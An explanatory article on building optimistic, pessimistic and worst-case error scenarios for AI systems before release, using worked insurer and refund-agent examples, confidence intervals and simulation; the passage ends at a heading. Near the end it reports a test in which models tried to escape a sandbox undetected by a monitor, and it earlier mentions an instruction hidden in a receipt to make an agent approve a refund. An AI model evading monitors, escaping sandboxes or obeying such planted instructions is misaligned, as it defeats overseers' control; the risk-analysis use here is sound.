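# Optimistic, pessimistic and worst-case error scenarios in risk analysis before an AI system is deployed

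## What are optimistic, pessimistic and worst-case error scenarios?

Before an organisation releases an AI system, its analysts can use three scenarios to estimate how much harm the system's errors might do. In the optimistic scenario, the system makes few errors and people catch most of them. In the pessimistic scenario, it makes more errors than its builders expect and people miss more of them. The worst-case scenario is the most harmful one the analysts are prepared to consider. The analysts estimate the total loss in each scenario, and whoever decides on the release weighs these estimates against the system's value.

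Suppose a health insurer has a system, built on a language model, that reads claims and sets the payments. The insurer expects 200,000 claims in the first year. Its staff tested the system on 1,000 old claims whose correct payments they already knew, and it got 10 wrong. Before deciding whether to release the system, a director asks how much harm its errors could do in that year. The 99% accuracy in the test isn't enough to answer this, because the director also needs to know how many errors staff will correct before any money is paid and how much harm the rest will do.

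### From errors to losses

An error is a wrong or harmful output: a valid claim refused, say, or a payment ten times too large. The error rate is the share of cases in which the system makes one. Exposure is the number of cases the system will handle in the period under analysis, and severity is the loss that one uncorrected error causes. Multiplying these together, with one more term for the checks around the system, gives the total:

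loss = exposure × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

Suppose the insurer's staff expect to miss one error in five, and estimate that each missed error costs $500 on average. At an error rate of 1%, 200,000 claims would produce 2,000 errors. The staff would miss 400 of them, and the year's loss would be $200,000.

A rate means little until someone specifies what it is a rate of. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian printing of the current international standard on risk assessment techniques (IEC 31010:2019), gives the example of a "5% chance of a supplier failing to deliver", which could refer to 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects and doesn't specify a time period. Similarly, an error rate of 1% could mean one claim in a hundred or one line in a hundred, and a claim may have thirty lines.

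The share of errors not caught depends on people as much as on software. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats risk as something that arises from using a system for a particular decision, rather than as a fixed property of the system. It judges the consequence of a wrong decision by severity, by probability, and by whether anyone can detect the error before it does harm, and it also considers how much weight the AI's output carries beside other evidence. Few errors will get through if a claims officer reads every file and treats the system's figure as a suggestion, but nearly all of them will if the payment goes out automatically. Risk managers sometimes speak of "gross" risk, which assumes the checks fail, and "net" risk, which assumes they work. Standards Malaysia warns that these terms are hard to define precisely and advises analysts to state their assumptions about the checks explicitly.

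Analysts usually measure severity in money, but some harms are hard to express that way. For example, a refused claim may delay someone's treatment. Losses in different units can't be added together, so analysts either convert them to a common scale or count harms such as delayed treatments separately.

Finally, a product doesn't show the factors behind it. A thousand missed errors at $200 each and a single one at $200,000 both total $200,000, though they would affect an insurer very differently. That is one reason to work through several scenarios instead of reporting a single number.

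### The three scenarios

An error scenario is a stated set of values for those terms, together with the total loss that follows. The optimistic scenario uses values at the favourable end of what the evidence allows, and the pessimistic scenario uses values at the unfavourable end. The worst-case scenario is the most severe one the analysts agree to consider. For the insurer they might look like this:

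| | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the year | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Share of errors not caught | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Loss per uncaught error | $300 | $800 | $2,000 |
| Total loss | $30,000 | $816,000 | $10,000,000 |

The optimistic and pessimistic columns give two estimates for the same ordinary year, both within the range of uncertainty. They differ widely because the insurer has tested only 1,000 claims and is partly guessing about its own staff. More testing would normally bring them closer together.

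The analysts derived the worst-case column differently, by assuming an accident. A software update makes the system misread every claim from a group of hospitals that submits 15% of the insurer's claims, and nobody notices for two months. That makes 5,000 wrong answers, or 2.5% of the year's claims, not counting ordinary errors. The error rate is not much higher than in the pessimistic column, but the loss is twelve times as large because the staff catch none of these errors and each one costs more. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault produces many errors together.

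A worst case can be an assumed accident, a bound or a figure set by a rule. A bound might be the total if every claim in the year were wrong and paid at the policy maximum. Rules for chemical plants may require the operator to assume a release of the largest quantity of a substance held in any single vessel. Fields define the term in competing ways, and few of the definitions mean the worst thing that could physically happen. A worst case often has no probability attached. According to Standards Malaysia, measures such as the "maximum credible loss" are mainly for situations where analysts can't easily define which safeguards might fail, or have too little data to estimate a likelihood. A director would therefore be wrong to read the table from left to right as three steps on one scale.

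### Not knowing the rate, and bad luck

The error rates of 0.5% and 1.7% come from the test. Ten errors in 1,000 claims give an observed rate of 1%, but another thousand claims might have produced six errors or fifteen. An upper confidence bound allows for this variation. A 95% upper bound is calculated by a method that gives a figure at or above the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, and for 10 errors in 1,000 claims it is about 1.7%. The corresponding lower bound, calculated to fall at or below the true rate equally often, is about 0.5%. Both bounds apply to next year's claims only if those claims resemble the old ones.

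Even if the insurer knew the error rate exactly, it couldn't be sure how many errors the coming year would bring. Standards Malaysia separates uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from the intrinsic variability of things like dice, which no research will remove. These are usually called epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Almost all of the insurer's uncertainty is epistemic, because chance variation largely averages out over 200,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1% and errors occurred independently, the year would bring about 2,000 errors, and in 95 years out of 100 the count would fall between roughly 1,910 and 2,090. But because the insurer doesn't know the rate, anything from 1,000 to 3,400 errors is plausible.

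At small scale, the opposite is true. A system that handles 100 cases a year at a known error rate of 1% will make no errors in 37% of years and three or more in about 8%. More testing won't reduce this variation, because the rate is already known.

Independence between errors is also a large assumption. An average error rate of 1% could mean that one claim in a hundred is wrong every year, or that every claim is wrong in one year out of a hundred. A small test in an ordinary year would not reveal the second possibility.

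### Measuring the bad end

Once analysts have estimated the probabilities of different yearly losses, they need ways to summarise the largest ones. The simplest is a percentile, the value that a stated percentage of outcomes do not exceed. If the insurer's analysts simulate 100 years and sort them from smallest loss to largest, the 95th loss in the list is the 95th percentile.

Banks gave the name "value at risk" to such a percentile when it describes losses over a set period. One investment portfolio in Standards Malaysia's text has a value at risk of 0.28 million at 5% and 1.6 million at 1%, meaning it has a one in twenty chance of losing more than 0.28 million and a one in a hundred chance of losing more than 1.6 million. Value at risk doesn't show how far losses could exceed those amounts.

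Expected shortfall partly fills that gap by averaging the losses in the worst stated share of outcomes. For example, if 95 of the insurer's 100 simulated years cost at most $0.9 million and the other five cost $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $12 million, the 95% value at risk is $0.9 million and the expected shortfall is $4 million. If the $12 million year cost $112 million instead, value at risk would not change, but expected shortfall would rise to $24 million. Neither number is a maximum, so calling either one "the worst case" could mislead readers.

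The gap between the pessimistic and worst-case scenarios depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that holds the rare large losses. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare so slowly that a few of them can dominate the total. Under a bell curve, an outcome more than four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times rarer than one more than two above it. Under a power law, a common description of heavy tails, doubling the threshold always makes losses above it rarer by the same factor. That factor is only 2.8 when the tail exponent is 1.5, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The international standard cautions against assuming a bell curve but states that techniques for extreme values are outside its scope.

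### The missing middle

Most sets of three scenarios include a middle case, whereas the set of optimistic, pessimistic and worst case has two unfavourable ones instead. Forecasters usually present a "best", a "middle" and a "worst" case, according to *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online textbook from OTexts, which adds that each scenario may itself be improbable. Financial modellers do much the same. A finance textbook from O'Reilly, for example, uses a base case, the expected outcome if all goes normally, between a best and a worst case that are both feasible. A feasible bad year is close to what the insurer's table calls pessimistic.

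The split is useful because it separates a poor year from a disaster, but it leaves out the best estimate, which the insurer put at a loss of $200,000. A director who sees only $30,000 and $816,000 in the table may well settle on a figure halfway between them, $423,000, which is more than double that estimate. The director also can't compare the system's likely cost with its likely savings, which is where most release decisions start. Adding a fourth column for the best estimate would easily fix this.

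That column needs a careful label, because "middle" could mean the most likely loss or the average loss. If losses are $100,000 a year in 90 years out of 100 and $5 million a year in the other 10, the most likely annual loss is $100,000 but the average is $590,000, so a planner who budgets for the most likely loss will run out of money.

### Where the method comes from

The scenario technique began in the military and later spread to economic and social questions, according to *Scenario Analysis*, a guide from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH). After the Second World War, Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote reports as people living in the future might write them. The writer Leo Rosten suggested calling these stories "scenarios", a term from Hollywood, according to Think Insights' *Scenario Planning*. Kahn wanted people to think through futures they preferred to avoid,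 above all nuclear war. A set of good, bad and middling numbers is very different from such a story, and some planners resent the change. Berrett-Koehler's *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* complains that companies which claim to do scenario planning mostly produce best-case, worst-case and status quo sets.

The words "optimistic" and "pessimistic" come from project management, where they described numerical estimates rather than stories like Kahn's. *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) records that the US Navy's Special Projects Office, which was building the Polaris missile, began a project called PERT in January 1958 to apply statistics to its schedules. For each task, an engineer who knew the work gave three estimates of how long it would take. The office's *Instruction Manual and Systems and Procedures for the Program Evaluation System* defines them. The optimistic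 time is one that the team has little hope of beating. The most likely time is the one that would come up most often if the team could repeat the task many times under the same conditions. The pessimistic time applies if "significantly worse luck than usual occurs", which is much milder than a catastrophe. If all three estimates were identical, the office wanted them checked for mistakes. It also advised against drawing a time scale on the chart, in case engineers read off the planned dates and adjusted their estimates to fit. PERT then turned the three times into a probability distribution with a weighted average.

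Both strands appear in the international standard on risk assessment techniques, published by IEC, the international body for electrical standards. The first edition (IEC, 2009) offered "best case", "worst case" and "expected case" as an example of a set of scenarios that analysts might use to see how far their results shift. It added that analysts who use such a set should make some attempt to express the probability of each scenario, which they often forget to do in practice. The 2019 edition dropped these three cases from its clause on scenario analysis. The rest of the clause is closer to Kahn, with a "story" for each scenario and a warning that speculative data can lead to unrealistic results that nobody recognises as unrealistic.

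For AI, there seems to be no standard that defines a set of three scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes comprehensive risk modelling for AI as still in its infancy. One group of researchers builds scenarios and another quantifies risk, often separately. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for risk scenarios and for estimates of each risk's probability and severity, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives each hazard an index and can grade its likelihood in words, from "frequent" to "improbable". *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors record a severity level and a likelihood level for every scenario and give their reasons. An analyst can use any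 of this to calculate optimistic, pessimistic and worst-case totals, but has to decide what the three words mean. "Pessimistic" may mean a 95% upper bound to one team and a manager's hunch to another, and a table won't show the difference unless the analysts write down which they used.

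## How is a three-scenario error analysis built, step by step?

Analysts define "optimistic", "pessimistic" and "worst-case" as they build the analysis, in eight steps. They first specify the system, its use and the period covered, then list the kinds of error and trace how each could lead from an output to harm. Next, they choose the parameters, set a value for each one in each scenario, and compute the losses. Finally, they test which parameter affects the losses most and record their assumptions.

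In an invented example, a retailer wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to decide refund requests. The retailer expects 1,000,000 requests a year. It tested the agent on 2,000 old requests whose correct outcomes its staff knew, and the agent got 12 wrong.

### Scope, errors and paths to harm

The first step is to define the use, because an error rate that does little harm in one job can be ruinous in another. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 774 AI cases for gaps between the performance a task requires and the performance a team can realistically achieve. Moderately accurate speech recognition, for instance, is good enough for voicemail but not for court records. So the retailer writes down that the agent will decide refunds of up to $1,000 and that staff will review some of its decisions before the money goes out.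 It also limits the analysis to one version of the agent and its first year. If the supplier replaces the model in the fifth month, the test results will be about a system the retailer no longer runs.

Next the analysts list the ways the agent can go wrong. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* separates harms that arise because a system fails at something people want from those that arise because it succeeds at something they don't. Misreading a purchase date is an example of the first kind. The second kind could occur if a fraudster hid an instruction in a receipt telling the agent to approve the refund, and the agent skilfully followed it. A test on old requests could easily miss this, since the customers who wrote them had no reason to try to fool an AI.

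The list can grow without end, so Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, advises analysts to work with classes of failure and leave out most variants. She also wants them to use near misses. The crew ignored several near misses before the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico. The retailer's near misses are the wrong refunds that staff happened to stop.

The analysts then trace each kind of error to whoever bears the loss. They can work forward from the error. For example, the agent misreads a date and approves a refund it should refuse, no reviewer checks the decision, and the retailer loses the money. They can also start from a harm, such as an honest customer who never gets a refund, and ask what would have to happen first. The agent would have to refuse a valid request, and the customer would have to give up without appealing. Working backward is useful here because a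 customer who gives up leaves no complaint in the retailer's records, so analysts who look only at the retailer's losses would miss the error.

### Parameters, values and losses

Tracing the paths shows which quantities the analysts need. For the refund agent, these are the four terms of the loss formula: the number of requests, the error rate, the share of errors not caught, and the loss per uncaught error. The error rates of 0.31% and 1.05% are the ends of a 95% confidence interval based on 12 errors in 2,000 tests. Suppose the retailer estimated the share not caught by planting errors among the cases its reviewers check, and estimated the loss per uncaught error from its accounts. The central column uses the best estimates, for comparison.

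| | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 0.31% | 0.6% | 1.05% |
| Errors | 3,100 | 6,000 | 10,500 |
| Share not caught | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Uncaught errors | 310 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| Loss per uncaught error | $40 | $100 | $200 |
| Total loss | $12,400 | $150,000 | $840,000 |

The worst case, like the insurer's, has a different cause. A faulty update goes live and nobody notices for three days. The agent handles about 8,200 requests in that time and gets 20% of them wrong. Staff catch none of these errors, and each one costs $1,000, the largest refund the agent is allowed to pay. The loss is about $1.64 million, plus the cost of ordinary errors during the rest of the year.

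The faulty update produces only about 1,640 errors, fewer than the optimistic scenario produces in a year. An analyst has to think of the update separately, because raising the pessimistic error rate would never lead to this scenario.

### Which parameter matters most

To see where better information would help, the analysts go back to the central scenario and change one parameter at a time.

| Parameter changed | Total at its optimistic value | Total at its pessimistic value |
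|---|---|---|
| Error rate | $77,500 | $262,500 |
| Share not caught | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Loss per uncaught error | $60,000 | $300,000 |

The loss per error affects the total most, so the retailer would learn more by checking what past mistakes cost than by running another 2,000 tests. In the worst case, the total depends most on how long it takes someone to notice the problem, which isn't in the table. Each extra day adds about $548,000, so an alarm that stops the agent after one day would save more than $1 million.

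Analysts in other fields do this early. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends starting with such tests and giving a full probabilistic treatment only to the parameters that matter. It also warns against dropping a parameter too soon and says analysts should explain every one they drop.

The last step under the 2025 framework for AI is to record the evidence behind each estimate and its quality, the main assumptions, possible biases, and how far the result would move if an assumption failed. For the refund agent, one entry might state that the 40% estimate for uncaught errors comes from a two-week trial in a quiet season, and that a figure of 55% in a busy year would raise the pessimistic total to $1,155,000. A director who reads that entry would know to ask about the rate of uncaught errors in December.

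### The stacking problem

The pessimistic column's total of $840,000 is much rarer than a once-in-twenty-years loss, because it combines a high error rate, careless checking and expensive mistakes. If three parameters are independent, the probability that all three exceed their 95th percentiles is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, so combining three 95th-percentile values does not produce a 95th-percentile loss.

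The chance of a loss this large is higher than one in 8,000, because very expensive mistakes could push the total past the same figure even at an ordinary error rate. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) gives the general rule that when a model multiplies independent inputs and the analyst sets each one at the same upper percentile, the result lies at a higher percentile than any of them. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each one is and which percentile the analyst picked.

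If three independent, equally uncertain inputs are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve, and each input's 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so setting all three at their 95th percentiles puts the total 3 × 1.645 of those standard deviations above its mean. But the standard deviation of the total is only √3 times that of one input, because independent highs and lows partly cancel. The total is therefore 1.645 × √3, or about 2.85, of its own standard deviations above its mean. This is the 99.8th percentile, so a loss at least that large occurs about once in 450 times.

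Stacking cautious assumptions has affected real regulation. For Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people exposed at a site should face a cancer risk above its goal. According to a 1993 article, *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the agency then issued guidance that combined so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups would have to protect people far more than the goal required. A regulator may want a wide margin of safety, but in the article's account the extra margin resulted from combining the assumptions and conflicted with EPA's own decision.

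The optimistic column has the same flaw in reverse, since it combines a low error rate, alert staff and small losses per mistake in the same year.

One simple remedy is to assign probabilities to the values before combining them. A technical report from SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, describes analyses that gave "reasonable" data a probability of 0.9 and "pessimistic" data a probability of 0.1, a split about as rough as the available information. The retailer could do the same with its central and pessimistic values. Three parameters with two values each make eight combinations. All three would be central 73% of the time and all three pessimistic 0.1% of the time. The total would be $300,000 or less 97% of the time. Anyone can check this by hand, but it leaves out values between or beyond the two chosen for each parameter.

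### Simulating the total

Monte Carlo simulation applies the same idea to a whole range of values. The analyst gives each uncertain parameter a probability distribution. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values to get a loss, stores the result, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The stored results show how often the loss exceeds any given amount.

Suppose the retailer uses lognormal distributions with the central values as medians. It treats 1.05% as the 97.5th percentile of the error rate, because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end, and it treats 40% and $200 as 95th percentiles. If the three parameters are independent, a long simulation gives a median loss of $150,000, an average of $178,000 and a 95th percentile of $392,000. The loss exceeds the pessimistic total of $840,000 in only about one run in 630. A director planning for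 a one-in-twenty year would use $392,000, less than half the pessimistic total. The retailer can still report $840,000, but it should say how rare such a loss is. EPA recommends calculating the single-scenario estimate as well and showing where it falls on the simulated distribution.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the three parameters are independent. In December, hurried staff may miss more errors just when the agent is handling unfamiliar gift purchases and the goods cost more. The next table keeps the same three distributions and changes only how the parameters vary together. The correlation in the middle row is between the logarithms of each pair of parameters.

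| Relation between the parameters | 95th percentile of the loss | Chance of exceeding $840,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $392,000 | 0.16% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $573,000 | 1.7% |
| All rise and fall together | $768,000 | 4.1% |

The median is $150,000 in every row, so a director who looks only at the typical year would see no difference. The stacked scenario becomes more realistic as the parameters become more strongly correlated.

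Analysts often have no data on how their parameters are related. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) multiplied two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and asked how often the product would exceed 14. A standard simulation, which assumes independence, gives 6.5%. If the relation between the two is unknown, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Measuring the correlation still leaves some uncertainty, because quantities with the same correlation can be related in many ways. The EPA advises analysts who suspect a relation but can't measure it to try a range of assumptions and report how the findings change. By Ferson's argument, varying only the correlation would cover a small part of what is possible.

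The same problem can occur within a single parameter. The retailer's central figure of 25% for uncaught errors might come from two checks, an automatic rule and a human reviewer, each of which misses half the errors. Multiplying 50% by 50% to get 25% is valid only if the checks fail independently. If good forgeries fool both checks, they may both miss the same half, and the central loss doubles to $300,000. If each check catches what the other misses, no errors get through.

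Ferson also objects that many analysts who know only a quantity's minimum and maximum assume that every value in between is equally likely. When a simulation multiplies two such quantities, extreme results look rare, although nothing in the evidence supports that. He prefers to carry the range through the calculation and report a range at the end. This avoids the unsupported assumption, but if the retailer did it with all three parameters, it would again have only a range of $12,400 to $840,000, with no idea how likely any value in between is.

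A simulation of ordinary errors also leaves out the faulty update unless someone adds it. The independent version produces losses above $1.64 million about twice in 100,000 runs, but these come from extreme values that happen to coincide and don't reflect how often updates fail. To include the update, the retailer would need a separate estimate of its probability.

Simulation takes time and expertise, so it isn't always worth doing. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* (2001) has assessors start with single-value estimates and go on to probability distributions only if the extra information could change the decision. The difference between $392,000 and $840,000 could change the decision if the refund agent would save $500,000 a year, but it hardly matters if the agent would save $5 million.

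### Weighting test scenarios

Some researchers have built such calculations into the testing of AI systems. An early example came from engineers at the German company Neurocat and at Volkswagen. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, defined the risk of deploying a model as its average loss over the situations it will meet:

risk = sum over situations of (weight of the situation × average loss in it)

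The weights add up to one and can reflect how often each situation occurs. A loss function assigns a damage to each output. For a self-driving car, the situations might include rain, fog and, with a small weight, a street sign that someone has tampered with. The loss function would assign more damage to missing a pedestrian on the road than to missing one elsewhere. The computer estimates the average loss in each situation by Monte Carlo sampling. The team called these averages key risk indicators and stored the underlying results, so that an analyst could change the weights without testing the model again.

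Suppose the retailer sorts its requests into typed (90%), scanned (9%) and attempted manipulation (1%), with average losses per request of $0.10, $0.50 and $1.50. The weighted average loss is $0.15 per request, or $150,000 over a million requests. If manipulation later grows to 5% and typed requests fall to 86%, the expected loss rises to $206,000. The retailer can calculate this without running new tests.

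Schwerdtner and colleagues tested a much simpler version of their framework. They distorted the test pictures for 20 image classifiers with changes in brightness, noise, rain, fog and deliberate attacks, and counted how often the classification changed. They weighted the indicators equally and treated every change as equally bad. The trial showed that the method could rank models by how well they cope with distorted pictures, but the team left setting realistic weights and damages for later work.

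### Numbers, words and bands

A weighted average, like any single total, can hide a rare but enormous loss. Paté-Cornell argues that expected loss alone is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extreme losses more weight than the average does. She wants the whole distribution of losses, including extremes that look improbable. She writes that after a disaster, people sometimes defend having ignored a rare failure by arguing that it was too unlikely to consider.

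Paté-Cornell is even more critical of ratings in words. Someone who calls a risk "high" may mean that it is likely, serious or frightening, so the rating mixes facts with preferences. Ratings also give no consistent way to compare a moderate chance of a serious loss with a high chance of a minor one. Her main objection is that they usually ignore dependence. In the refund example, a reviewer could call both checks "fairly reliable" without asking whether they miss the same errors. The probability rule she relies on makes that question hard to avoid, because the chance that both checks fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first has. For the refund agent, the second number might be 50% or 100%.

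Nobody has good statistics for a new system, but Paté-Cornell argues that a probability can express a degree of belief based on all the available evidence, including tests, similar systems and expert opinion. The first analysts of nuclear power plants, for example, drew on experience with submarine reactors. Writing an estimate down as a number lets others challenge it but doesn't make it accurate, and readers may mistake a guess of 3% in a spreadsheet for a measurement.

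*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses broad numerical bands to rate risk. Assessors break a path to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that result is partial evidence for the probability of one step. The assessors then place the whole scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity bands. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Level 4 includes both a harm of at least $10 million with a chance above one in ten and a harm of at least $200 million with a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

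Bands this wide suit estimates that may be wrong by a factor of several, and they discourage false precision. The framework's designers acknowledge that the results remain subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that seems justified. This rule protects against complacency, but a team that applied it at every step of a long path would again compound cautious values.

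The scale is also meant for harms to society. Its lowest severity band starts at one death or $10 million in damage, so even the faulty update, at $1.64 million, would fall below it. The retailer could use the method but would have to set its own bands, starting perhaps at $10,000.

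## How are error rates estimated from test results?

The refund agent's optimistic and pessimistic error rates, 0.31% and 1.05%, both come from one test in which it got 12 of 2,000 requests wrong. Analysts rely on tests like this because they can't work out a large neural network's error rate from its design. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that mathematical methods for proving how a system will behave don't scale to such networks.

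### From a count to a range

Suppose the agent's true error rate is p and the n test cases are independent of each other. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k errors) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n cases go wrong. The analysts know n and k and want p, so they try different values of p and calculate the chance of 12 or fewer errors for each. At a true rate of 0.8%, the agent would average 16 errors per test and make 12 or fewer in about 19% of tests, so 12 errors would not be unusual. At 1%, the chance of 12 or fewer falls to about 4%. At 1.05% it is about 2.5%, and the analysts use this rate as the upper end of their range.

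The lower end of the interval is 0.31%, the true rate at which the agent would make 12 or more errors in 2.5% of tests. Statisticians call the result a 95% interval because the 2.5% chances at the two ends add up to 5%. This version is the exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval.

As with the insurer's upper bound, the 95% describes how the method performs over repeated tests. This doesn't mean this agent's rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.31% and 1.05%, because that probability would also depend on what the analysts had reason to believe before the test.

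Analysts also need to specify whether they are using a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% beyond each end, or a one-sided 95% upper bound, which leaves 5% above it. For 12 errors in 2,000, the one-sided bound is 0.97%. Using it instead of the interval's upper end lowers the pessimistic scenario's total from $840,000 to $776,000, if nothing else changes.

A common shortcut estimates the range as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). For the refund agent it gives 0.26% to 0.94%, which is too low at both ends because small counts aren't distributed symmetrically around their average. The shortcut fails when a system makes no errors, because the square root is then zero and the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, however few tests were run.

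More testing narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the retailer ran ten times as many tests and saw 120 errors in 20,000, the interval would be about 0.50% to 0.72%.

### When a system makes no errors

If the true rate is p, a system gets through n independent cases without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

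(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n tests produce no errors and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tests without an error, the true rate could still be 0.3%. A system with that rate would make about 30,000 errors in 10 million uses.

When tests find no errors, the lower end of the range is zero however few tests the analysts run, so an optimistic scenario based on it would have no errors. Analysts can get a more useful low or central value by adding half an error to the count, among other methods. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated rates as (errors + ½) / (tests + 1) so that they could compare rates as ratios even when they had counted no errors. After 1,000 tests without an error, the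 formula gives about 0.05%, or 5,000 errors in 10 million uses, but this estimate depends heavily on the added half error.

Confirming a very low error rate requires a very large test. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million cases if there are no errors, or about 4.7 million if there is one error.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish the very low failure rates required of software such as aircraft flight controls. If the target is one failure per billion hours, the formula above requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running at once would still need about 340 years.

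*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does a similar calculation for self-driving cars. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a developer would need to test them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the developer would presumably have replaced the software many times by then.

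A company can run a language model on 3 million cases quickly, but someone has to know the right answer to each one. Some statisticians try to extrapolate to failures rarer than any seen in testing, but this requires further assumptions.

### What counts as an error

The formulas start from a count of errors, which depends on the scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill, using different names, wording or layout in each question. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

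On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right. The strictest scoring rule counted a family of four questions as a success only if the model answered each question correctly four times. Under that rule, the same five models averaged 86%, so their error rate rose from about 3% to about 14% even though only the scoring had changed. The next table gives the error rates of two of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, under five scoring rules.

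| What counts as a success | Error rate, GPT-6.2 Astra | Error rate, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers in a family is right | 0% | 0.7% |
| At least one of four answers to a question is right | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| A single answer is right | 2.2% | 8.8% |
| All four answers to a question are right | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| All 16 answers in a family are right | 7.6% | 37.0% |

The right row for a scenario depends on the job. If a system decides each case once and every wrong decision costs money, the single-answer rate applies, and Astra would make 2,200 errors in 100,000 cases. If a job consists of 16 such steps and a single error ruins it, the last row gives a closer estimate, with 7,600 ruined jobs in 100,000. The lenient rules make sense only where someone can recognise the right answer among several, as a programmer can by running the code.

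An analyst can't calculate the other rates from the single-answer rate alone. If Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers to a question right with probability 0.978^16, or 70%, far below the 92.4% that Kelly and colleagues found. Its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Asking it again would therefore be a poor safeguard, because if the first answer was wrong, the second usually would be too.

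An error rate estimate also needs a rule for how to count refusals. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score under the strictest rule from 67.4% to 63.0%. In a refund office, though, a refusal might only mean that a clerk has to spend a few minutes on the case.

Leaving refusals out altogether can change a rate even more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest sandbox, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's runs. If it refused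 equally often in the weakest sandbox, it got out undetected in about 16% of runs there. The 45% would suit a scenario in which an attacker has already found a way past the refusals.

### Related test cases

The binomial interval treats every test case as a separate piece of evidence. But five requests from the same customer may share the same odd receipt format, and an agent that misreads one may misread all five. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

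effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group. The correlation within groups, ρ, is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

Suppose the retailer's 2,000 requests came from 400 customers with five requests each, and ρ is 0.25. The divisor is then 2, so the test provides only as much information as 1,000 independent cases. The observed rate is still 0.6%, but the interval for 6 errors in 1,000 cases is 0.22% to 1.30%. The pessimistic total rises from $840,000 to $1,040,000.

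In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. By the formula, the 544 questions gave as much information as about 340 to 430 unrelated ones.

Repeated answers to the same question are usually much more alike than answers to different questions. Each model gave 3,264 answers, and treating Astra's as independent would give its 97.8% score a margin of ±0.5 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues instead used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole families at random, allowing the same family to be drawn more than once, and measures how much the recalculated score varies. This gave a margin of ±1.5 points, so Astra's 3,264 answers gave only about as much information as 370 independent ones.

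Both methods require analysts to know which cases belong together. If 50 requests came from one template and nobody noticed, the interval would still be too narrow.

### Mistakes in the grading

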